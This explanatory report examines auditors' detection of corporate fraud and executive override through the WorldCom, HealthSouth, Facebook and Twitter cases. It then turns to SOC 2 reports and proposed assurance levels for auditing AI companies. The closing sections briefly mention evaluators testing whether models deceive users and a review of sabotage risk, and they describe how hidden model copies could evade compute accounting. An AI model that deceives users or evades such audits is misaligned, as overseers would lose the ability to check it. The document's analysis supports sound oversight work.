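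Beasley and colleagues also looked for differences that an outsider might have noticed. Of the companies accused of fraud, 26% had changed auditor shortly before or during the fraud, compared with 12% of those not accused. If 1% of all companies commit fraud, these rates imply that a company that changes auditor has about a 2.1% chance of being one of them. The models of auditor tenure discussed earlier predict more undetected fraud after a change. But the cause may run the other way, because executives who plan a fraud may get rid of an auditor who asks too many questions.

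Board characteristics were even less useful for distinguishing fraud companies from the others. By 2001–2004, the two groups' boards no longer differed significantly in composition, and both groups' audit committees had about three members and met about four times a year. An outside assessor who confirms only that such a committee exists and meets therefore learns little about whether it restrains executives.

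### Whether control reports give a warning

Beasley and colleagues found no sign that auditors warned of fraud in their opinions on companies' controls before it came to light. In the few cases where a company was subject to such an opinion, the auditor had called the controls effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts. The evidence is thin, because only 61 of the 347 companies had issued false accounts for periods after 2002, and fewer still needed an opinion on their controls.

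It also seems to conflict with the link Donelson and his co-authors found between general control weaknesses and later fraud, but both findings can be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies report a weakness, and 2% of those 100 commit fraud, twice the rate among the other 900.

| | Companies | Frauds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a weakness | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Reported none | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
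| All | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% |

Companies that report a weakness are twice as likely to have a fraud as those that don't, yet nine of the eleven frauds occur at the 900 companies that report none. Knowing that a company reported no weakness lowers the estimated chance of fraud only from 1.1% to 1.0%.

The finance chief can make a clean report even less informative, because she helps decide what the company says about its own controls. If she is overriding one of them, she has a strong reason not to draw attention to it.

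### Frauds that nobody found

These studies include only frauds that someone discovered. Auditors, like everyone else, missed the undiscovered ones, so leaving them out overstates the share of frauds that auditors catch. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave researchers a way to estimate how many frauds go undiscovered.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Its clients had to find new auditors, and investors and others examined them more closely because Andersen had audited them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares frauds that came to light at these former clients with those at other large companies. It counts a company as a former client if Andersen signed one of its financial reports in 2001. It includes only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and emerged during a set period afterwards,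 so the extra scrutiny could have exposed these frauds but not caused them.

Suppose a fraction f of companies in each group was committing fraud. Let d be the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal conditions, and D the chance under the extra scrutiny. The share of other companies with an exposed fraud is then f × d, and the share of Andersen's clients is f × D. Dividing one by the other removes f, the number that nobody knows:

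(share exposed at other companies) ÷ (share exposed at Andersen's clients) = d ÷ D.

In an invented example, 3% of other companies and 9% of Andersen's clients had an exposed fraud. If the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients exposed every fraud, normal scrutiny would expose only one-third of frauds (3% divided by 9%), and two-thirds would stay hidden. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the hidden share would be larger.

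In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. On that basis, they estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Their 2014 draft estimated that a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The confidence interval evidently does not capture all the uncertainty, because the central estimate moved that far between versions.

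The calculation is also valid only if fraud was equally common in both groups. There is some reason to doubt this, since the researchers' own 2009 draft cites work showing that people knew Andersen's audits had deteriorated before Enron. If Andersen's clients committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, the same ratio of one-third would mean that up to half of frauds normally come to light, rather than up to a third, which still leaves at least half undiscovered.

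Other estimates do not suggest that 10% is far too high. *Fraud Power Laws*, a paper on why large frauds keep recurring, cites a 2018 estimate by Zakolyukina that 10% to 22% of firms misreport each year. Estimates depend heavily on the definition used. According to Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of public companies materially misstate their accounts, but many of those misstatements may be honest mistakes.

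Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate of how often auditors publicly expose fraud. If a third of all frauds come to light and auditors expose 10.5% of those, auditors expose about 3.5% of the total. With the auditors' higher share after 2002, the figure would be 8%. Both estimates are probably a little high, because the auditors' shares leave out frauds that companies revealed themselves.

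The Andersen episode also helps show whether auditors miss fraud because they do poor work or because nobody could have found it. If closer scrutiny exposed about three times as many frauds, most of those could have been found earlier. Journalists, regulators and lawyers presumably deserve some of the credit, since they can use evidence that an auditor would not normally see. But the earlier audits apparently missed many frauds that could have been detected.

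### Frauds that auditors stop early

Leaving out deterred and corrected frauds biases the statistics in the other direction. Suppose the pump company's auditor finds the finance chief's $3 million entry in February and makes her reverse it, so the company publishes its true profit of $17.6 million. Shareholders have nothing to sue over and the SEC would probably have no false accounts to pursue, so neither Beasley's study nor Dyck's would include the case. Both studies would also miss the auditor's effect if she never posted the entry because she expected the auditor to find it.

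Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see frauds caught before they become public, or measure how much fraud any safeguard prevents. These gaps could matter a great deal. The two columns below describe invented groups of companies that would look identical to a researcher.

| | Effective audits | Weak audits |
|---|---|---|
| Executives tempted to falsify the accounts | 100 | 45 |
| Deterred by the audit | 40 | 0 |
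| Caught by the auditor before publication | 15 | 0 |
| Published false accounts | 45 | 45 |
| Exposed later by anyone | 15 | 15 |
| Exposed later by the auditor | 2 | 2 |

In each group, the researcher would find 15 frauds, including two that an auditor had exposed. Yet the effective auditors caught 17 of the 60 executives who attempted fraud (28%) and deterred another 40, while the weak auditors caught 2 of 45 (about 4%). Even with a perfect estimate of undiscovered fraud, the researcher could not tell the groups apart, because each has 30 published frauds that nobody found.

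The studies support the conclusion that auditors seldom expose a fraud once the company has published false accounts. The common claim that audits rarely catch override goes further than this evidence. The finding is still bad news for anyone who relies on a clean opinion, because the frauds that auditors prevented elsewhere do not make the remaining ones easier to see. But it does not mean that companies would lose little by abolishing audits.

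The ACFE survey is weak evidence of how much fraud audits prevent. The median loss was $100,000 at organisations with an external audit of their financial statements and $150,000 at those without, and frauds lasted 12 months instead of 15. But ACFE reports a larger reduction in losses at organisations with employee support programmes (36%, against 33% for audits) or a code of conduct (50%), and a code of conduct is unlikely to stop more theft than an audit does. Organisations that have these measures are probably better run in other ways. Every organisation in the survey had also suffered a fraud, so it can't show how often audits deterred fraud entirely.

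Accounting firms' files might provide better evidence, because they should show how often auditors made managers correct the accounts before publication. But they wouldn't always show whether a manager had overridden controls, because a finance chief who agrees to reverse her entry can call it a mistake, and the auditor may record it as one.

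## Four cases of executives and controls

Fraud statistics show little about how executives get staff to carry out improper orders, but investigators and regulators have described this in detail for a few companies. At WorldCom and HealthSouth, senior managers told staff to falsify the accounts, and enough complied for the fraud to last for years. At Twitter, the new owner reportedly told staff to open the company's systems to an outsider, and they limited the outsider's access. The Facebook case is relevant because the outside assessor started from management's own account of its controls, although no override was proven.

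### WorldCom

Between 1999 and 2002, staff at the US telephone company WorldCom made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) explain how this happened in *Report of Investigation*. All three had joined WorldCom's board after the fraud and drew on interviews and millions of pages of documents. They could not interview chief executive Bernard Ebbers, finance chief Scott Sullivan or the outside auditors at Arthur Andersen, so they often know what people did but not why.

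WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. Executives told investors that these came to about 42% of revenue, when the true figure was typically above 50%. In 1999 and 2000, Sullivan and his subordinates hid about $3.3 billion of line costs, mainly by using up money that the company had set aside for future bills. When that money ran out, they recorded $3.5 billion of line costs as assets, as the pump company's finance chief did with her $3 million of costs.

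WorldCom's accounting policy prohibited recording these costs as assets, and staff normally approved and tracked capital spending using a form called an Authorization for Expenditure. In July 2000 a manager suggested treating some line costs as assets. The controller, David Myers, and the head of general accounting, Buddy Yates, rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. Nine months later, operations managers reported that they could not cut costs enough to reach the 42% target. Within three days, a director in general accounting gave a colleague a single page of amounts and account numbers, and she posted the first entries directly into the ledger without an Authorization for Expenditure. She saw nothing odd in this, because she often posted entries of $500 million or more without detailed support.

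The entries affected the records of other departments, so more people had to help each quarter, and they became less willing.

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | How staff reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2001 | $544 million | The manager who posted the entries had no concerns |
| Spring 2001 | $560 million | A manager in another department decided the accounting was wrong and began looking for a new job |
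| Summer 2001 | $743 million | The head of capital reporting had doubts, but used a figure that Myers gave him on a Post-it note |
| Autumn 2001 | $841 million | One of his managers refused to adjust a report, so he did it himself |
| Early 2002 | $818 million | Two managers refused to arrange or post the entry, and an accountant posted it two weeks later |

The refusals achieved little because someone else always did the work. None of these people took effective action to expose the entries until the spring of 2002. Many feared for their jobs, and the head of capital reporting also feared for his immigration status. They had few places to complain. Staff believed that the internal audit department reported to Sullivan, and it mostly did. Only two complaints about unethical accounting are known to have reached the human resources department. The company did nothing about either, and both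 employees who complained soon left.

Andersen had several chances to find the entries. It relied heavily on WorldCom's controls and, for capital spending, checked authorisations and small samples of projects. The false entries had no authorisations and belonged to no project, so they were outside the population Andersen tested. Andersen also used software to look for unusual changes in the figures, but Sullivan's entries kept the cost ratio from changing.

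In June 2001 Andersen's team met to brainstorm about fraud. They named improper recording of costs as assets and late entries by head office as significant risks. They judged both unlikely and did not change the audit plan. Andersen regularly asked for a list of significant late entries, but Beresford and colleagues found no such list in its files. WorldCom repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to its computerised ledger. Andersen accepted the refusals and did not tell the audit committee, which met for as little as three to five hours a year.

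WorldCom's staff also hid evidence from Andersen. In August 2001 Andersen sent them its plan to test certain construction accounts, where the false assets were then recorded. Within a week, a manager had moved the first $544 million out of those accounts and split it into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. He labelled them "SS Capacity", apparently after Scott Sullivan, which made them easy for insiders to find.

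WorldCom's internal auditors nearly found the entries in late 2001, when a chart showed $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate". One auditor asked what the projects were. Someone soon revised the chart, and the final report showed $174 million, with a footnote about the rest. In July 2001, Myers had told the employee who ran security for the accounting system to keep internal audit out of the area that held head office's adjustments. The employee did so.

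In May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, brought forward a follow-up audit. On 29 May the head of capital reporting mentioned "prepaid capacity", the accountants' name for the false assets. Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter, but she carried on. One of her managers, Gene Morse, got into the computerised journal system and quickly found an entry, because its amount was large and round. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked an accountant to explain an entry she had posted. She sent them to Yates, who sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not invent any. WorldCom announced the problem on 25 June.

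Access to the ledger would probably have exposed the fraud much sooner. An operations director who received full access that spring, for a different project, found the entries within minutes. Andersen could also have compared total capital spending with the total that managers had authorised. Its own files showed transfers of $2.7 billion out of the construction accounts for the first nine months of 2001, while a schedule from WorldCom showed $5.6 billion. Beresford and colleagues are not certain that the false assets caused this gap, but they found no sign that Andersen had looked into it. These audits therefore failed mostly because of poor work, not because the fraud was too well hidden for any auditor to find.

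### HealthSouth

HealthSouth ran more than 1,800 health-care facilities. In March 2003 the SEC sued the company and its founder, Richard Scrushy, for overstating earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleges that senior officers showed Scrushy each quarter how far profit had fallen short of Wall Street's expectations, and that he told them to "fix it". Accounting staff then allegedly met to decide which false entries to make. They called these "family meetings" and themselves "family members".

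The complaint also accuses HealthSouth of failing to maintain adequate internal accounting controls, so the outside audit was probably the main obstacle. The staff planned their entries around it. To raise profit, they often lowered the estimate of how much of each patient's bill insurers would refuse to pay, because an estimate leaves a limited paper trail. Every such entry needs a matching one elsewhere in the accounts, so they invented assets at many facilities under the label "AP Summary". They varied the amounts and kept each one below the size that the auditors questioned.

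By the third quarter of 2002, HealthSouth had overstated its assets by roughly $800 million, or 10% of the total. That is an average of about $440,000 for each of its 1,800 facilities. The company reported a pre-tax profit of $434 million for 2001, when the true figure was about $9 million.

Forensic Legibility, an unsigned online case summary, argues that giving less scrutiny to small items is standard audit practice, not a deficiency. This practice works for honest mistakes but does poorly against accountants who know the size limit. An easy remedy is to add up all entries with the same label, so that many small entries show up as one large total.

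The auditors did question one invented asset during the audit of the 2000 accounts. Staff altered a real invoice for something another facility had bought and gave it to them. When the auditors asked for lists of the assets at particular facilities, staff produced new copies in which they had replaced "AP Summary" with the name of a specific piece of equipment. After that, checking the company's documents could reveal little. The auditors would have found the equipment missing if they had visited the facility, and the supplier could have told them where it had sent the real purchase. They might also have found the original label by extracting the list from HealthSouth's system themselves.

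Many people knew about the fraud. The SEC alleges that senior officers and accounting staff periodically tried to persuade Scrushy, who was giving the orders, to stop, and that in 1997 he answered, in substance, "not until I sell my stock." The SEC's *Kenneth K. Livesay, Angela C. Ayers, Kay Morgan, Cathy C. Edwards* announces charges against five of the company's staff, one of them for giving the auditors a falsified invoice. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Sues Two Former HealthSouth Finance Chiefs* reports that two former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and that the SEC accused one of them of directing junior staff to make false entries.

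In mid-2002 the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate, which may have had some effect at HealthSouth. Some officers there worried about the consequences, and Scrushy allegedly agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings in future. But he and the finance chief then swore to the false 2001 accounts.

The fraud came out after authorities began an insider-trading investigation in August 2002, according to a timeline from HCCA, an association for health-care compliance staff. Insiders then cooperated with the government, and the first guilty pleas followed in March 2003. Accounting Today's *HealthSouth to Pay $100M in Deal with SEC* puts the eventual estimate of the overstatement at $2.7 billion. A jury acquitted Scrushy of the criminal charges in June 2005, but an Alabama judge held him liable for the fraud in a civil suit four years later. The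 guilty pleas leave little doubt that executives ordered false entries, though Scrushy's own role was disputed.

### Facebook

In 2012 Facebook agreed to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. According to the U.S. District Court's *US v Facebook Opinion Approving Deal*, the company had to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address risks to its users and monitor how well it worked. It also had to commission an outside assessment every two years, and it chose the accounting firm PwC to do this.

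For its attestation report, *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017), PwC examined "Management's Assertion" that Facebook had a comprehensive privacy programme with effective controls, and judged it against "Company-specific criteria". A letter from Facebook (2015) describes the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

PwC did more than take management's word. The contents page of its report (PwC, 2015) lists a summary of interviews and a section of more than 30 pages on controls, tests and results. But Facebook had designed the 61 controls that PwC tested, and the tests could not reveal a risk that none of those controls covered.

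PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively for the two years to 11 February 2017. During that period, in late 2015, Facebook discovered that the developer of a personality app had sold users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The app had collected the data in 2014, when Facebook still let apps do so. The misuse affected 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained PwC's assessment under freedom-of-information law.

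This does not show that PwC tested badly. The app collected its data before the assessment period began, although EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates Cambridge Analytica's collection to 2014–2016, which would overlap with that period. The published report is also heavily redacted, as the Daily Herald notes, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what PwC examined. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* says it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the misuse.

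If Facebook didn't tell PwC about the matter, PwC needed its own sources to learn of it. If Facebook did tell PwC, then PwC either considered the matter and still found the controls effective, or treated it as outside the assessment, in which case the fault would lie in the scope rather than the testing.

The assessments existed mainly because of the FTC, but the FTC was unsure what they covered and had to ask Facebook what PwC had done. In June 2015 FTC staff asked how PwC had dealt with the companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", though it offered to speak to the FTC directly. It explained that affiliates Facebook ran independently were outside the assessment, except where they used Facebook's own controls. According to EPIC (2018), FTC staff had similar concerns about the 2017 report. PwC replied in a short letter that Facebook's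 description of the process was consistent with the report.

Journalists exposed the affair in March 2018 with the help of a former Cambridge Analytica employee. *The Guardian* had published an early version of the story in December 2015, in the middle of PwC's assessment period. An assessor who searched the news for Facebook data misuse and asked the company for its file on each case would probably have found this one.

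In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. According to the FTC's summary of the complaint, the government had accused Facebook of, among other things, failing to maintain a reasonably designed privacy programme. PwC had concluded nearly the opposite. Under the new order, the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions (FTC, 2019). Facebook may not mislead the assessor. According to JD Supra, Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC must approve its choice.

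The order also creates a privacy committee of the board, which no manager may join. The committee must discuss privacy risks with the assessor, both with and without management present, and can remove the assessor only if the FTC agrees. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and the FTC (2019) warns that a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties.

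These changes address most of the weaknesses in the earlier assessments, but the word "primarily" still leaves the assessor considerable discretion. The disputes have also continued. In later proposed findings, the FTC alleges that Facebook told users it had cut off data to apps they no longer used, while some data continued to flow before and after the new order took effect.

### Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon invited several outside writers to examine its internal records. An FTC order issued earlier that year required Twitter to control access to every database of user information and to any system that could open a user's account. In early December one writer tweeted that her team had "extensive, unfiltered access" to the company's communications and systems. Her claim seemed to contradict what Twitter had told the FTC about its controls, so the agency's staff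 asked questions.

The FTC (2024) described its findings in a letter from its chair, Lina Khan, to the House Judiciary Committee. Musk had reportedly told staff to give one outsider "full access to everything at Twitter. . . . No limits at all." The company assigned this person a laptop and an internal account, and planned to add "elevated privileges" beyond those of an ordinary employee. Longtime security employees feared that this access would expose private user data and violate the FTC's order. They arranged for Twitter employees to operate the systems for the writers, who never received direct access.

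The letter mentions no outside assessment of these events. They became known because the writers boasted about their access, and FTC staff then got the details from Twitter's answers and former employees' sworn testimony. The FTC might have found out sooner if the company's systems had automatically notified someone outside management whenever a non-employee received an account with unusual rights.

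Whether this was attempted override is debatable. Musk ran the company, and an owner can usually change its rules on who sees what. But he could not change the FTC's order alone, and the company had tried and failed to get a court to end it. According to the FTC, following his instruction would have violated the order. COSO's definition of override also requires an illegitimate purpose, and Musk might say he wanted to open Twitter's past decisions to public scrutiny. He may not have thought about private messages at all.

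Musk's supporters in Congress accused the FTC of harassment. According to DP Tribune's *Jordan presses FTC chair on Elon Musk 'obsession'*, Representative Jim Jordan complained that the FTC had sent twelve demand letters with more than 350 requests in ten weeks. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee challenged the FTC's demand that Twitter identify every journalist it had given access to. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biden-Harris FTC Chair Lina Khan ‘Weaponized’ Agency Against Elon Musk* (2024) says that Khan called for an immediate vote on the order days after Musk's deal to buy Twitter became public. Khan denied that the purchase was the reason.

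These complaints are about the agency's motives and the breadth of its questions, and they do not show that the former employees' testimony was wrong. They are still a reason for some caution, because Khan was defending her own investigation and her letter cites a newspaper for Musk's exact words.

The safeguard was also fragile, because the outcome depended on a few experienced employees who had stayed and were willing to intervene. By Khan's account, the executives in charge of privacy, information and compliance had all left, and nobody was still responsible for keeping the company's data policies in line with the order.

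### Who could refuse, and who could report

| | Whose help the executives needed | What records survived | What staff did | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | Staff in at least three accounting departments | Ledger entries, often without supporting papers | Several refused, but others did the work | Internal audit |
| HealthSouth | A group of senior and junior accounting staff | False entries, some disguised for the auditors | Some urged Scrushy to stop | An insider-trading investigation, then insiders |
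| Facebook | No improper order is known | Assessment reports, heavily redacted in public | Unknown | Journalists and an outside whistleblower |
| Twitter | Staff who could grant access | Company answers and sworn testimony | Security staff limited the access | The writers' tweets, then the FTC |

These cases can't show how often executives override controls or how often staff stop them. Each is included because it came to light and left detailed documents. If an employee quietly refused an improper order and the executive gave up, there is probably no report of it. The cases also differ too much to count together, since only WorldCom and HealthSouth involve false accounts, and Facebook may involve no override at all. They can still show what is possible, such as an order going ahead after several people refuse it.

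At WorldCom, an executive needed only one willing person to post an entry. Suppose five people can post it, and each would refuse with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%,

so the executive gets the entry posted about two-thirds of the time, even though most people would say no. Reporting works the other way round, because one report may be enough. If each of the five has only a 20% chance of reporting the order to someone who will act on it, the chance that at least one does so is

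1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Refusal would be far more powerful if the entry needed all five people, since any one of them could then block it.

The WorldCom staff did not decide independently, so the second figure is too optimistic for a company like that. They had the same bosses and the same fear of losing their jobs, and whatever kept one of them quiet probably kept the others quiet too. Ten more people in the same position might have added little to the chance that someone would speak up, but an outlet they trusted could have changed many of their decisions at once.

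Twitter's security staff had some advantages over WorldCom's accountants. They could cite a regulator's order instead of an internal policy, and they seem to have controlled how access was granted in practice. They could also offer a compromise that let the writers see much of what they wanted, which WorldCom's accountants could not do because Sullivan needed a particular number. One case cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

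The accounting frauds also left traces that an access override might not. Every false reduction in WorldCom's costs had to appear elsewhere in its books as an asset, and other departments had to adjust their records to match. Those entries were still in the ledger when Morse searched it a year later. If someone gives an outsider an account for a week and then deletes the account, no other records have to match, so the only trace may be a log that the same person can erase.

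Cooper could also take her findings to people other than Sullivan. Although she reported mostly to him, early in the audit she told audit committee member Max Bobbitt and the new outside auditor at KPMG about the entries. Both encouraged her to continue. When Sullivan later asked Bobbitt for a few more days before the rest of the committee heard about the entries, Bobbitt refused.

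## What outside assessors now say about access controls at AI companies

Regulators set the terms of the outside checks on Facebook, but a company that isn't under a regulator's order can still pay someone to examine its controls. A common choice is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on the controls that protect customers' data and keep a service running. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* dates SOC reports to 2011 and calls them one of the most popular examinations of their type. An AI company could use one to support a claim about who can access its models, but only if it worded the claim carefully.

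### A SOC 2 report, part by part

In May 2026 the assessment firm Schellman issued its *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* on OneTrust, which sells compliance software. It is a type 2 report, so it covers both how OneTrust designed its controls and whether they worked. The report spans 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026 and concerns one product, which helps other companies collect evidence for their own security certifications.

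OneTrust wrote the description of its system and signed an assertion that the description met the criteria and that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively all year. The AICPA sets the criteria, but OneTrust chose which categories to include (security, availability and confidentiality), identified the risks and stated the controls. Schellman then tested those controls and printed each result beside the control. Facebook also designed the controls that its privacy assessor tested, but that assessor used criteria specific to Facebook, whereas SOC 2 criteria are the same for everyone.

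Controls in a SOC 2 report exist to help the company keep its commitments and meet its own system requirements. OneTrust's commitments are to its customers, and include keeping the service available 99.95% of the time each month and showing customers' confidential information only to people who need it. An AI company could keep promises like these while its chief executive used an unreleased model however he liked. The report would cover that use only if the company wrote a restriction on its leaders into its commitments or requirements and included its internal models in the system description.

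The system's boundary matters for the same reason. Schellman did not examine OneTrust's other products or the controls at Amazon, which hosts the service, and its opinion assumes that Amazon's controls worked. An AI company might similarly include its public chat service within the boundary but leave out the computers where researchers keep the next model.

Schellman tested controls by asking staff about them, watching them operate and inspecting records. It used samples, and where possible it pulled the full list of items directly from a system to make sure nothing was missing. One control required background checks on new employees. The assessors inspected the list of hires and the query that produced it, found that nobody had joined that year, and reported that they had therefore not tested whether the control operated. Reporting this is good practice, and it would matter for model access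 too. Finding that no executive asked for access is very different from finding that every executive's request had two approvals, but a careless report could record both as a pass.

The assessor agreed with all three parts of OneTrust's assertion "in all material respects". The report also warns that any system of internal control has inherent limitations, including "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". This general warning does not identify who might circumvent them. A reader could fairly conclude from the report that the stated controls operated during the year, but could not rule out that an executive had bypassed one.

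### Whether the assessor has to look for override

The OneTrust examination followed the AICPA's attestation standards, including the section on examinations (AT-C 205), and ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. According to Schellman, the assessor learns about the system and the company's commitments, assesses the risk that the description is wrong or the controls failed, tests the description and the controls, and evaluates the description as a whole.

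Nothing in this summary resembles the three override procedures of a financial audit, though the full standards may require more than it describes. According to the summary, the assessor also performed "such other procedures" as he considered necessary. These could have included a search for override, but the opinion does not list them. The financial procedures would need changes to work for access controls. An access system has no warranty estimates to review, for example, so someone would have to work out an equivalent.

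SOC 2 criteria do touch on executives, because they borrow principles from COSO's framework, including that the board is independent of management and oversees internal control. OneTrust listed three controls under this principle, all about a management committee of a chair and "supporting leadership members". The assessors read the security policy and the minutes of executive team meetings for a sample of quarters, and noted no exceptions. This is evidence that managers meet regularly, but not that anyone independent watches them. OneTrust has a board, which hears about control deficiencies "as appropriate", but none of the three tests concerned it.

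Another principle is that the company considers the potential for fraud, which the assessors tested by checking that the annual risk assessment had done so. For whistleblowing, they confirmed that OneTrust had a policy and an anonymous channel, but didn't report who reads the complaints. These tests don't suggest poor work, since each fits the control OneTrust had stated, but those controls had little to do with what executives could do without being caught.

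Other SOC 2 reports may involve less work. Journal of Accountancy describes software vendors who promise companies "compliance" within weeks or even hours, though SOC 2 examinations never use that term. Some vendors pass the work to small accounting firms that may sign large numbers of reports. A director at the firm that assessed OneTrust complained that the reports in one such set were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". He and the other critics compete with these firms, and the article gives no count of the bad reports. The vendors reply that their tools make the reports cheaper and more accessible.

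Even so, the article gives readers a reason to check whether a report relies too heavily on inquiry, where the assessor takes the client's word, as a rushed report may. For override, this is about the weakest evidence available, since the people answering may include the executive concerned or staff who depend on her.

### What outsiders have examined at AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed how outsiders assessed leading AI developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access any customer has. They mainly tested what models can do and, increasingly, what models tend to do, such as whether they deceive users. Few looked at how a company governs itself or at the controls around its models. The work was voluntary and usually under confidential contracts, and developers could influence its timing, scope and publication.

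The paper by Brundage and colleagues highlights some better examples. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage. Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work before it released its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. The paper does not describe any of these as a test of who inside a company could use its models, or of whether executives followed the access rules.

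A company may have commissioned such a test without publishing it. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers, business partners, regulators and others who know the system, so an AI company could have one that covers access to internal models without the public knowing. But a report that nobody outside has seen can do little to support a public claim about the company's leaders.

Brundage and colleagues also explain how an assessment can mislead even if it is accurate about what it examined. A developer has many versions of its models, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor may find the public product well controlled and never see a riskier version. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) poorly. Both problems are especially serious for override, because a leader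 who wanted to misuse a model would presumably choose the internal version with the fewest safeguards.

### Assurance levels and managers who deceive

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs below are loose estimates, and the dates are from the paper, as of January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Deception the auditor could detect | Cost | When feasible |
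|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; access to the system and limited documents | No intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, some logs and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
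| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all advanced AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on their own evidence, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest.

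Financial auditors, by contrast, are not allowed to assume that managers are honest, and must look for management override even in cheap audits of ordinary companies. The AAL scheme leaves most of the search for deception to levels that were not yet feasible when the paper appeared, because of the cost. Ruling out deception by a determined company might take special hardware, several independent audit teams and years of monitoring.

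That is a good reason not to promise such certainty, but it doesn't justify skipping a smaller search. Financial auditors don't rule out deception either, but they look where it is most likely and sometimes find it. An AAL-2 auditor already has staff interviews, records of past incidents and some logs, which would be enough to start a search.

The scheme also treats the company as a single party that is either honest or deceptive, but override often divides a company. At WorldCom, the finance chief deceived the auditors while several of his own staff disapproved and most of the board knew nothing. At an AI company, the security engineers might be eager to tell an auditor what the chief executive had asked them to do, so a modest audit may be more likely to catch one rogue leader than a company whose staff all lie. But a compliance manager who signs an honest statement about access may not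 know what the chief executive has done.

Even an AAL-3 audit could miss an executive who overrides access controls to run an AI model in secret. One of its main tools is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power so that a large secret project would leave a gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company owns 100,000 AI chips and the auditor can account for 99% of their work. The other 1,000 chips may be too few to train a new leading model. But if one copy of an existing model needs 16 chips, an executive could run about 60 copies on them without the auditor noticing. The executive could also run copies on chips that are accounted for, under the name of a real research project. Brundage and colleagues expect only AAL-4 audits to detect small hidden jobs and secret systems with their safeguards removed.

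Some of their other proposals would help sooner. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, which Andersen did not do when WorldCom refused to open its ledger. They also want protected channels and rewards for employees who report that a company has withheld information. They recommend these measures for the highest levels of assurance, but a protected channel needs almost no new technology.

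The paper is less helpful on who should be told when a leader is under suspicion. Full reports would go to the board, to company executives and in some cases to regulators. The company could correct factual errors first, which is fair to an honest company but would show a dishonest executive what the auditor knows. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and someone other than the company would pay for the audit, but the paper provides for neither at the two lower levels.

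Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, and would gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to be careful with the paper's general case for auditing. There is less reason to doubt its account of what the cheaper audits cannot detect, because describing those limits does little to promote those audits.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois and California have since passed laws on AI auditing. None of the three laws directs auditors to look for cases where a company's leaders override its controls.

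| Law | Main dates | Who has to do what | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Large AI developers must have an audit every year | The developer, which then publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state |
| California SB 813 | State rules due by 1 January 2028 | The state designates expert auditors, but no developer has to use one | The state and legislature receive yearly reports on the auditors' own methods |
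| California AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | People who audit AI for compliance with state law must register | The company under audit |

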